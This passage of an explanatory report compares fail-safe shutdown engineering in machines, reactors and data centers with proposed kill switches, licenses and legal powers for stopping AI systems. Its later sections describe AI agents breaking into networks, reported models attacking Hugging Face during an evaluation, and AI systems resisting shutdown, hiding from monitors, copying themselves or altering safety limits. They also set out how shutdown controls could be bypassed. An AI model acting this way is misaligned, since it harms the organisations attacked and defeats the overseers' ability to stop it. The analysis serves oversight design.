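A short circuit in one of the transistors cannot keep the motor running either. It short-circuits the drive's internal direct-current supply, which blows a fuse or destroys other transistors. A random fault is also unlikely to start the motor, because turning it takes a complex switching pattern. Two simultaneous faults could make the motor jerk by up to half a turn, depending on its design. The motor terminals may remain live, so an electrician still needs a separate isolating switch.

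### Two channels, monitored contacts and reset

According to Werner and colleagues, a stop signal that passes only through the drive's microprocessor can reach at most performance level b, the second lowest of five reliability grades. Most machines need a higher level, which usually requires two independent channels.

An emergency stop button typically has two contacts in separate circuits. Current flows through both in normal operation, so pressing the button or cutting either wire stops the machine. Inside the motor drive, one circuit can supply the upper three transistors and the other the lower three. The motor needs current through both groups, so switching off either group removes the torque.

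With two channels, a fault in one may go unnoticed because the other still stops the machine, much as a manual trip at Salem hid the failure of the automatic one. Machine builders use monitored contacts to detect such faults. A contactor, a large relay that switches motor power, has a rigid link between its main contacts and a small monitoring contact. If a main contact welds shut, the monitoring contact cannot return to its normal position, and the safety circuit prevents the machine from restarting.

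This check happens only when the machine stops, and stops may be rare. Where testing would interrupt production, the drive standard allows test intervals of a year, three months or a day, depending on the safety level and circuit design.

Releasing an emergency stop button should not restart the machine, because someone may still be inside it. Some drives restart as soon as the safe torque off signal ends. A manual reset prevents this by keeping the power off until someone has checked the area and pressed a separate button. The machine then waits for a new start command.

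The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, by default requires level c for emergency stops and the stricter level d for protective stops, according to IBF Solutions. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when someone walks through a light beam. The difference makes sense because people rely on protective stops routinely and use the emergency stop button only as a backup.

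### How far a robot arm travels

Suppose that a robot arm is moving at speed v when someone crosses a light beam. The arm continues at full speed during the reaction time, t, and then slows at a constant rate, a. It travels:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 2 meters per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², this gives:

2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.6 m

The table compares this with a faster arm and with an arm that has no torque, so that only friction slows it, at an assumed 1 m/s². The last column uses an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

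| Case | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Distance a person walks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, motor brakes the arm | 0.6 m | 0.5 s | 0.8 m |
| 4 m/s, motor brakes the arm | 2.0 m | 0.9 s | 1.4 m |
| 2 m/s, torque off, friction only | 2.2 m | 2.1 s | 3.4 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance. If torque is removed immediately, the arm travels almost four times as far as it does when the motor brakes it, which is why many machines use a category 1 stop. Robot arms usually also have mechanical brakes that close when power is lost, so they do not normally coast like this.

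A category 1 stop depends on the drive to slow the arm. Werner and colleagues warn that in the simplest version, a timer cuts the torque after a fixed delay and nothing checks whether the arm is slowing. If a fault made the arm accelerate at 5 m/s² during a half-second delay, it would travel 1.8 meters and reach 4.5 m/s before the timer cut the torque. A better version monitors the speed throughout and cuts the torque as soon as the arm fails to slow as planned.

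The revised ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and sections on safety functions that limit them.

### Suspended loads

A motor that is holding up a load has to keep producing torque. If safe torque off removes it and a brake takes 0.2 seconds to close, the load can fall:

½ × 9.81 × 0.2² ≈ 0.2 m

By then it is moving at about 2 meters per second. In a planned stop, the drive can avoid this by closing the brake before removing the torque. In a power failure, the brake has to close by itself, so designers use springs to apply it and electric current to hold it open.

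The brake is now the part that must not fail. German guidance recommends a second brake wherever someone could be under the load, along with regular brake tests, according to STOBER's *Safety technology*. The 2025 robot standard has separate sections on holding position and on power loss.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

A two-legged robot cannot rely on a brake in the same way. It stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints and feet, so locking the joints mid-step could make it topple, and removing the torque could make it collapse. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it.

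A simple model gives an idea of the danger. If a robot 1.7 meters tall topples like a uniform rigid rod, its head hits the floor at:

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s, or 25 km/h

Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes a little over a second. A robot whose knees buckle would land differently, but anyone within about 2 meters could still be at risk. Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper* proposes adding a "fall zone" to the usual formula for the safe distance between people and machines.

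A safer stop would let the robot crouch or sit before removing its torque, as in category 1, or keep it balanced and standing still, as in category 2. Both need power and working balance software. If that software has failed, the robot may fall anyway, so engineers also need to control how it falls and keep people out of the way.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 does not solve this problem. It replaces the term "safety-rated monitored stop" with "monitored standstill," according to ANSI, the American standards institute. In a monitored standstill, the robot stays powered while a safety function checks that it does not move. That suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a balancing robot may have to step to avoid falling. Britain's MTA, a manufacturing trade association, notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes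 balancing robots.

A study group at IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most existing standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable without active control. According to The Robot Report, the group called for measures of stability, test methods and standards for how robots respond to a fall.

ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers legged robots and those that balance on wheels, but not robots in homes or public places. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, and the standard had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. A second part will follow, with rules for integrating these robots into workplaces.

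## Why data centers are built to keep running

When a data center loses outside power, batteries take over within milliseconds and diesel generators start, so the computers keep running. The same loss of power makes a pressurized water reactor's control rods fall, which stops fission.

### From the grid to the batteries and back

A computer's power supply typically stores enough energy to run it for only about 20 milliseconds. To keep computers running through longer disturbances, data centers use an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has a battery and sits between the grid and the computers. Large units supply 2 to 5 MW each, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the organization that writes North America's grid reliability standards. Some data centers instead put a small unit of 3 to 4 kW in each rack of computers.

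Power is voltage times current, so a UPS has to draw more current to deliver the same power when the voltage falls. At 85 percent of normal voltage it needs 18 percent more current, and at 50 percent it needs twice as much. Schneider Electric's traditional units switch to battery when they reach their current limit, according to the manufacturer's presentation in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). The table shows how such a unit responds to a brief voltage dip.

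| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| UPS stops drawing grid power and the battery takes over | 3 milliseconds |
| Breakers cut off the faulty line and the voltage recovers | 42–66 milliseconds in a 2024 event |
| UPS stays on battery until the grid has been stable long enough | 1 second |
| UPS gradually moves the load back to the grid | 10 seconds |

If the grid stays down, the batteries only have to last until the generators take over. Emergency generators should do so within 10 seconds, according to King's training presentation *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure*. Some sites use a heavy flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries. After that system takes over, staff usually have to move the load back to the grid by hand.

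### The four tiers

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, has ranked them in four tiers since the mid-1990s, according to TechTarget's *What are the Uptime Institute's data center tier standards?* The table is based on Traver's *Mission Related*, a presentation from the institute.

| Tier | Requirement | What can still stop the computers |
|---|---|---|
| I, basic capacity | Enough equipment for the load, on one power path | Most failures and much maintenance |
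| II, redundant components | Spare components, but still one path | Failure or maintenance of the path |
| III, concurrently maintainable | Staff can take any component or path out of service without stopping the computers | An unplanned failure |
| IV, fault tolerant | The computers keep running after any single failure and its consequences | Emergency power-off, some fire suppression, sabotage |

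Spare equipment alone does not make a site fault tolerant. If a data center needs two generators and has three, all connected to one switchboard, it can lose any one generator, but a switchboard failure cuts off all three. Tier IV therefore requires physically separate equipment and at least two active power paths. After any failure, the remaining equipment must be able to carry the full load without staff having to act. Cooling must also continue without a break, and the generators must be able to run at that load without a time limit.

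Most data centers are built to Tier III, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. The Uptime Institute (2021) advises owners to match the tier to the business, since a higher tier may waste money on less critical services.

Under the institute's definitions, an outage means losing the computers, and a loss of utility power is an expected event. Reactor designers also expect to lose power, but for them the dangerous failure is a reactor that keeps running. The difference is mostly in the consequences of stopping, because a data center would be physically easy to shut down. Its computers stop producing heat when they lose power, so it has no equivalent of decay heat.

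### Northern Virginia, July 22, 2026

At 7:56 a.m., a wire on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion Energy, the local utility, suspects that badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Breakers cut off the line in 33 to 50 milliseconds, as designed, then reclosed several times because many faults on power lines clear by themselves. This fault did not, so each reclosing caused another voltage dip.

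| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | Line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Breakers reclose and trip again |
| 7:56:33 | First wave: 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Breakers reclose, trip and stay open |
| 7:57:40 | Second wave: 1,099 MW leaves |
| About 8:06 | Grid operator has the imbalance back within limits |
| Within 30 minutes | Data centers have returned to the grid |

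Total load for PJM, the region's grid operator, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or about 3,800 MW (3.8 percent). Dominion's area lost 22 percent of its load. The two waves add up to more than the net drop, perhaps because some load had returned before the second wave.

Power plants were suddenly producing more than customers were using. The surplus sped up their generators and raised the grid's frequency slightly, from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092 hertz. The voltage also rose, because lightly loaded lines run at a higher voltage. Capacitor banks, which support the voltage when demand is heavy, now pushed it too high.

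PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage. By that account, the event had positive feedback: losing load raised the voltage, which caused more load to disconnect. Automatic protection and operators stopped the rise by disconnecting capacitor banks and connecting coils that lower the voltage. Ting, a company that measures grid disturbances with sensors, found the largest voltage swings in Virginia and Maryland. There was no wider blackout.

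### The events of 2024 and 2025

*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centers disconnected from the same utility's grid in July 2024, and about 40 did in February 2025. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes both events and a later, milder one.

| Date | Cause | Load transferred | Time until load returned |
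|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | Failed lightning arrester | About 1,500 MW | More than 3 hours |
| February 17, 2025 | Tree on a line | About 1,500 MW (PJM) or 1,800 MW (Dominion) | More than 3 hours |
| June 19, 2025 | New fault on the February line | About 1,300 MW | 20–90 seconds |
| July 22, 2026 | Wire pulled from its sleeve | About 3,800 MW | Within 30 minutes |

In July 2024 the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Together the dips lasted about a third of a second, which the batteries could cover. But many data centers also had controls that typically switched the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until staff reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

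Before the June 2025 fault, data centers had changed their trip settings after discussions with Dominion. The faults may have differed in other ways, but the much faster return suggests the new settings made a large difference.

Both waves in July 2026 came within 10 seconds of an attempt to reclose the line, so dip counters may have contributed then too. Dominion's findings are preliminary, and its timeline does not show why each site left the grid.

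### Why the computers never noticed

The grid lost thousands of megawatts of demand, but the computers inside the data centers kept drawing the same power, first from batteries and then from generators. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, points out in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a data center's own records would show such an event as a success.

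Data centers use cautious transfer settings because moving to battery costs them almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers can be very expensive. Owners therefore accept many unnecessary transfers. Reactor designers accept spurious trips for a similar reason, but they bear the consequences themselves, whereas the grid bears the consequences of a data center's unnecessary transfers. Companies have also copied the same designs from site to site, which makes the transfers a common-cause failure for the grid.

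Emanuel Bernabeu of PJM said the data centers were "too sensitive" to voltage and were disconnecting too early, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. Savalia instead blames the 2024 problem on poor coordination, because the dip counters did not account for how utilities reclose their lines. The 2024 figures support Savalia, since more than four-fifths of the lost load disconnected on the third dip. Bernabeu's explanation better fits a data center that disconnected because of high voltage in 2026.

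### Ride-through rules

Regulators and grid operators are now writing ride-through rules, which require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. PJM filed its proposal with federal regulators on November 16, 2026. It would take effect on January 16, 2027, for new sites of 50 MW or more, and existing sites would have at least another year, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). A September draft from PJM (2026) gives these minimum times:

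| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect at once |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | Indefinitely |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The rules would still let batteries protect the computers. When the voltage is below 50 percent, a site may draw as little grid power as it needs to, but it must return to 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers. Schneider's traditional UPS would miss this deadline because it waits one second and then takes about nine more to reach 90 percent, assuming a steady increase. With updated software, it can do so in 0.3 seconds.

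PJM's draft also bars sites from transferring solely because they have counted a certain number of dips. If equipment limits require a counter, the site must still tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The July 2024 disturbance had six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and would have been within these limits.

Texas put similar rules into effect in August 2026 for sites of at least 75 MW. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) notes that the Texas rules exempt many sites that were already running or had signed agreements before November 14, 2025. So a cluster of older data centers could still disconnect from the grid at the same time.

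NERC's first standards for data centers passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent a proposal to federal regulators in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM doesn't expect NERC's minimum ride-through times until 2027.

Smolaks (2026), in *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes*, warns that when a data center stays connected to the grid, voltage swings could damage the controls of cooling and electrical systems that have no UPS, and describes a larger UPS for the whole building as one solution. PJM's draft lets cooling equipment disconnect when the voltage falls below 35 percent. Returning to the grid can also cause problems, because sites that recharge their batteries at the same time add a surge of demand.

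### The emergency power-off button

Data centers are designed to keep their power on, but firefighters need a way to cut it. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button for this. King traces the main American fire standard for computer rooms, NFPA 75, to a 1959 fire in a Pentagon data center, where someone had stored magnetic tape too close to a lamp.

Under the US National Electrical Code, the emergency power-off button must disconnect the room's computers, the cooling equipment that serves them, and the UPS and its batteries. If it opened only the breaker from the utility, the UPS would keep the computers running, as it does in a blackout.

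People sometimes press the emergency power-off button by mistake, thinking that it opens the door. A single press can stop even a Tier IV data center, because the Uptime Institute does not require the design to survive an emergency power-off.

Since 2011, the electrical code has allowed designers to put the emergency power-off button outside the computer room. The code requires the button only if they use its relaxed wiring rules for computer rooms. Even then, it exempts some critical sites that have an approved shutdown procedure, qualified staff on duty at all times, and fire detection and suppression. Moving or omitting the button reduces accidental outages but can delay cutting the power in a fire.

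A data center's emergency power-off button can work through either type of coil found on a reactor's trip breakers. A cut wire disables the button without anyone noticing if the coil is a shunt trip, but shuts down the room if it is an undervoltage coil.

### AI training sites

Training a large AI model is easier to interrupt than a service with live users. The computers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, and can restart from the latest one. If they save a checkpoint every T minutes, an outage at a random time destroys T/2 minutes of work on average. For a cluster that costs $200,000 an hour to run and saves every 30 minutes, the average loss is:

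0.25 hours × $200,000 = $50,000

The owner also pays for computers that sit idle during the outage and the restart. But a few such losses a year may cost less than backup generators for the whole cluster. Developers therefore often provide less backup for the training computers than for storage, networking and other services. For example, Microsoft said in 2025 that it had left out generators and UPS systems for the AI processors at its Fairwater site in Atlanta and would rely on a highly reliable grid connection.

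Ride-through is harder with less backup power. Without a UPS or other stored energy, a 60-millisecond dip could crash a training run. When thousands of processors work in step, losing some can stop the rest, and restarting may take minutes. PJM's draft would allow two seconds for recovery, so a training site might need batteries to protect the grid even if its owner could tolerate the interruption.

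## Shutdown on loss of power or permission for AI-run facilities

An AI running in a data center can control a factory, laboratory or power plant. Hazards in a factory are physical and nearby, such as heat, pressure or a moving arm, so a valve or switch can respond to them without the controller. The hazard from a data center is what its computation does elsewhere, for example in another company's network, and the building itself may show no sign of trouble.

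### A chemical plant with an AI controller

Suppose an AI controller feeds a reactive liquid into a cooled vessel. In the safe state, the feed valve is shut and the cooling water is still running. The trigger is a temperature switch wired directly to the feed valve. At 120 °C the switch opens and cuts the valve's current, and a spring shuts the valve. If the pressure still rises, it pushes open a relief valve. Neither the switch nor the relief valve accepts commands, so the controller cannot override them.

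*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that refineries and chemical plants already use separate shutdown systems. A laboratory can use one to remove the torque from a robot arm. A power plant can fit its turbine with a spring-held bolt that flies outward and trips the steam valves if the turbine spins too fast.

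These devices protect against a bad controller only if they share nothing with it. If the 120 °C limit is stored on the plant's network, the controller might be able to change it, which would effectively bypass the device.

A trip can also come too late, because shutting the valve does not remove the liquid that is already in the vessel. Suppose that the vessel holds 1,000 kilograms of solvent, that each kilogram of reactive liquid releases 500 kilojoules, and that the mixture has a specific heat of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per °C. If m kilograms have not yet reacted when the valve shuts, and the cooling cannot keep up, the temperature rises by as much as:

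ΔT = 500m / (2 × (1,000 + m))

With 100 kilograms, the vessel heats up by 23 °C to 143 °C. With 600 kilograms, it heats up by 94 °C to 214 °C. A controller that let liquid build up in a cold vessel, as happened at Bayer's plant, could therefore cause an explosion even after a successful trip. A feed tank that holds only 100 kilograms and that staff refill by hand would prevent this whatever the controller did.

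Cutting power to the whole plant would be a mistake here because it would also stop the cooling pump. A blackout would be safe only if the plant had a raised water tank and a cooling valve that fails open.

The plant also needs a way to respond when it loses its controller, especially if the AI runs in a distant data center. One option is a watchdog relay, which receives a pulse from the controller every second. If the pulses stop, the relay opens and the plant goes to its safe state. This detects a controller that has stopped working, but a controller that is giving dangerous commands may keep sending pulses normally.

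### A data center that runs an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, uses 200 of the 10,000 servers in a shared data center and has broken into several hospitals' networks. In the safe state, those 200 servers are stopped and disconnected, and a copy of the model and its records is kept for investigators.

In the chemical plant, the valve trips on temperature, which is itself the hazard. No instrument in an AI facility can provide a similar trigger, because a server may draw the same power whether the agent is preparing invoices or attacking a hospital. A person or a monitoring program therefore has to judge what the computation is doing.

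Cutting power to the whole site would stop 50 times as many servers as necessary and interrupt service for customers who use the other 9,800. It would also leave some of the harm, because passwords the agent had stolen would still work for anyone who had received them.

Physically shutting off an AI agent is easy if someone knows where it is running. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, 2026). However, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut off at a single point.

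### Computers that need continuing permission

In a hold-to-run design, the computers would stop unless someone kept permitting them to run. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrived. A slower version would give each chip a license that expires unless the authorities renew it.

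The table compares this with a power contactor that needs a continuing human signal, and with an ordinary hand-operated breaker.

| Design | What stops the computers | Who can forge or withhold the signal | Reach of a spurious trip | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring chip license | License runs out | Anyone with the signing key can forge it; the authority, or anyone who blocks its messages, can withhold it | Possibly every site that uses the licensing service | Let licenses expire on a sample of busy chips |
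| Contactor with human signal | Missing signal, cut wire or dead coil | Anyone who can tie down or imitate the button can forge it; whoever is on duty can withhold it | One site or hall | Withhold the signal from one row of racks at a time |
| Hand-operated breaker | A person opens it | There is no signal to forge, but someone could keep staff away from the breaker | One hall | Open each breaker during maintenance |

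A chip license would rely on a digital signature, a code that the authority produces with a secret key and that the chip can check but not produce. The chip would also need a clock that nobody can turn back, or an old license would never expire. Testers can easily confirm that a chip stops on time, but showing that nobody can forge a license is much harder. Testing a few chips provides little evidence about the risk of a stolen key, which would work on all of them.

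The length of the license sets a tradeoff between fast shutdowns and spurious ones. Suppose that the licensing service fails ten times a year for an average of one hour, with the lengths following an exponential distribution. If every chip always has T hours left on its license, the number of spurious shutdowns per year is:

N = 10 × e^(−T)

The figures below are for the training cluster described earlier, which costs $200,000 an hour to run. Each shutdown destroys $50,000 of work on average and leaves the cluster idle for another hour, which costs $200,000, for a total of $250,000.

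| Time left on license | Longest run after permission ends | Spurious shutdowns per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 9.8 | $2.5 million |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 3.7 | $920,000 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 0.025 | $6,200 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | Almost none | Almost nothing |

Six hours is a less favorable tradeoff than it looks, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time. This distribution also makes outages that last for days far rarer than they are in real services. The authority would be under pressure to keep everyone running, and might end up using a program that renews every license automatically. The chips would then still stop if the program failed, but nobody would be deciding whether they should run.

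The contactor has a similar problem if it relies on a person pressing a button. One press every ten minutes is 52,560 presses a year, and missing one in 10,000 would shut the site down about five times a year. Allowing either of two people to press the button would nearly eliminate these trips if they made mistakes independently, but either could then keep the site running against the other's judgment. Staff might also wedge the button down, as some Australian train drivers did with their pedals. Requiring them to type a new number shown on a panel each time would prevent that, but someone who mistakenly believed all was well could still keep the site running.

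Like an emergency power-off button, the contactor must also cut off the batteries and generators.

Unlike the other mechanisms, a hand-operated breaker stays closed until somebody opens it. Its advantage is that software cannot hold it closed or, if it has no motor, close it again. But a well-built data center feeds its computers through at least two power paths, and operators must open all of them to shut the computers down. This redundancy makes an outage less likely but also makes a deliberate shutdown less reliable. If each of two breakers has a 1 percent chance of jamming, the computers have about a 2 percent chance of staying on.

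Opening one breaker at a time during maintenance would not reveal a third, forgotten power path. Only shutting down the whole hall would, and few owners would want to pay for that. Adding an undervoltage coil, as on a reactor's trip breakers, would make the breaker a hold-to-run device, which opens when the coil loses voltage.

### The American bills

Most of the 2026 proposals rely on someone ordering a shutdown. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The German broadcaster DW notes that this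 means disabling technical processes, without a physical switch.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes interfering with a shutdown, hiding from a monitor and altering safety restrictions without permission, so the Secretary could issue an order before anyone was hurt, much as a reactor trip is meant to operate before the fuel melts.

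The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, but its wording does not make clear whether that covers a test that affects a company outside the test. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. A court might decide that the attack was no longer part of the test once it reached Hugging Face.

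A company would have to obey an order "as soon as practicable" or face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would earn more by keeping it on than it would lose to the maximum fine, although the Attorney General could also take the matter to court. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

Other bills followed, none of which is law. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two from September: the Stop Rogue AI Act, which calls for federal standards on controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act. Feldgoise and colleagues also count Senate bill S. 5417 among the proposals to require kill switches.

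### California and Britain

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend whether the law should require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organization continually checking that the switch works. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier.

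The continual check is the most useful part, because an untested shutdown mechanism can fail unnoticed.

The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. Starting December 7, legislators can propose bills to carry out the recommendations.

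In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The full quotation in the headline refers to superintelligences "created in the US." That is a fair objection to relying on a national switch for protection against foreign systems, but a weaker reason for having no way to stop an AI system in a British data center.

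### Why cutting the power is slow

Feldgoise and colleagues describe shutdown mechanisms at several levels, from chips and buildings to software and networks. Each level has an "intervention owner," the party with the technical control to carry out an order, which may not be the company that developed the AI. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data center, or blocking one internet address or many. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, whom to call, and how to check that it worked.

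*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, arranges the possible responses in six ordered levels.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the AI | The activity is hidden, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect from networks and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
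| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on equipment the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

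Their example is an agent that a mid-sized firm adapted from a licensed model and runs on rented equipment. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations. The original developer has no control over it, and the firm's own records show nothing wrong. The House bill might not help much here. The firm probably earns far less than $500 million from AI, so the bill would not cover it unless the Secretary widened the definition, and the developer would be unable to obey an order.

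Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power in such a case. Finding the right building could take time, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it and can be done in many more places, which are smaller and less conspicuous. Backup generators kept data centers running through two recent losses of grid power. Officials' legal authority is also uncertain, so if the companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is a court order to the data center operator, which also takes time. Officials might disregard these obstacles in a national catastrophe, but probably not in the less extreme cases the report covers.

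If each of the six rungs failed independently 10 percent of the time, all six would fail together in one case in a million. But if 5 percent of each rung's failures came from a cause that disabled all six, they would fail together in about 5,000 cases in a million. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI system that resisted shutdown could be such a cause. Another could be people failing to agree quickly enough that the AI was out of control.

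### An order compared with a missing permission

A shutdown that depends on an order is energize-to-actuate, because someone has to detect the problem, decide to act, reach the right person and have that person carry out the order. If any of these steps fails, the AI keeps running. When the AI runs on a permission that expires unless renewed, most of the same failures stop it.

| What goes wrong | Ordered shutdown | Expiring permission |
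|---|---|---|
| Communications fail during an emergency | AI keeps running | AI stops when the permission expires |
| The responsible official cannot be reached | AI keeps running | AI stops when the permission expires |
| The company refuses to act | AI keeps running until a court or another party intervenes | AI stops, if somebody else grants the permission |
| False readings convince everyone that all is well | AI keeps running | AI keeps running |
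| A copy runs on equipment outside the scheme | Copy keeps running | Copy keeps running |
| Communications fail with no emergency | AI keeps running, as it should | Spurious shutdown |

A shutdown that runs without people can still depend on a stop signal. OpenAI revised its emergency response after the Hugging Face attack, and Axios reports that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." That could be much faster than waiting for a manager, but if a monitoring program has to detect the problem and send a stop signal, the agents keep running when the monitor crashes. OpenAI could make this step fail-safe by letting agents work only while the monitor keeps signaling that it is working.

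Permission that expires is the better design when messages are lost or officials are absent. It does not protect against false readings, which may be the more likely problem with a capable AI system. It also causes spurious shutdowns, and for a data center with thousands of customers, the harm from these goes well beyond lost revenue.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that a copy may be running somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up on new computers faster than people can find it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that shutting down servers and data centers faster may be "a minor palliative" for rapid gains in AI power. Vermeer thinks a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible, but that local action could have been enough for the incidents so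 far. Unlike a local switch, chip licenses would also stop copies on other licensed chips, but they would not affect chips that companies have already installed without them.

Backup power is easier to deal with. It keeps the computers running if a utility opens a line outside the fence, but not if an operator opens the breakers between the batteries and the computers. This is a good reason to work on the fourth rung before the sixth.

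Shutting down a widely used model would also disrupt the businesses that rely on it, and McEachran advises them to plan for this. The House bill would have the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may be unsafe if it has the same fault. A facility like the chemical plant above would be safer with its own watchdog and safe state, so that stopping the AI trips the plant instead of leaving it running without a controller.

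The switch could also do harm. A July 2026 opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner* was headlined *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. An official could shut down a company for political reasons, and someone with stolen credentials could do so for ransom.

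The House bill lets a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request does not suspend the order, and it counts as denied if the Secretary does not answer within five days. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the request was denied, costing the training cluster in the earlier example about $34 million in idle time. Suspending every order on request would be worse, because a company could then keep a dangerous system running by filing a petition.

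Dividing the authority would make abuse harder. If chips ran on licenses from any two of three independent bodies, no single body could shut them down, and a thief would need two keys to keep them running. But if only one body recognized a real danger, it could not stop the chips. Requiring all three licenses would let any one body stop them, but would also make mistaken and malicious shutdowns more likely.

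Vermeer worries that nobody would use the switch, because a company that shuts down its own system loses money and gives its competitors an advantage. An expiring license would ease this problem, since the company would no longer have to decide to shut it down. Whoever renews the license would instead face the pressure to keep the system running.

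## Whether AI systems can have self-limiting feedback

An expiring license or an open breaker limits an AI system from outside. Reactivity feedback works without outside intervention, because the heat from a rise in power slows the chain reaction. An AI system with a similar property would meet more resistance as its capability or resource use grew, even if nobody was monitoring it.

### Four tests

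The reactor cases suggest four tests for any proposed feedback:

1. It opposes growth across the whole operating range. The RBMK's power coefficient was negative in normal operation but positive in the low-power state in which the Chernobyl accident began.
2. It acts before harm is done. Doppler broadening is almost immediate, while the core of a fast reactor can take minutes to widen.
3. The system that it limits cannot remove it. A controller that withdraws control rods can cancel a reactor's feedback.
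4. Small trials can measure it. EBR-II's staff started their loss-of-flow tests without scram at 16.7 percent power.

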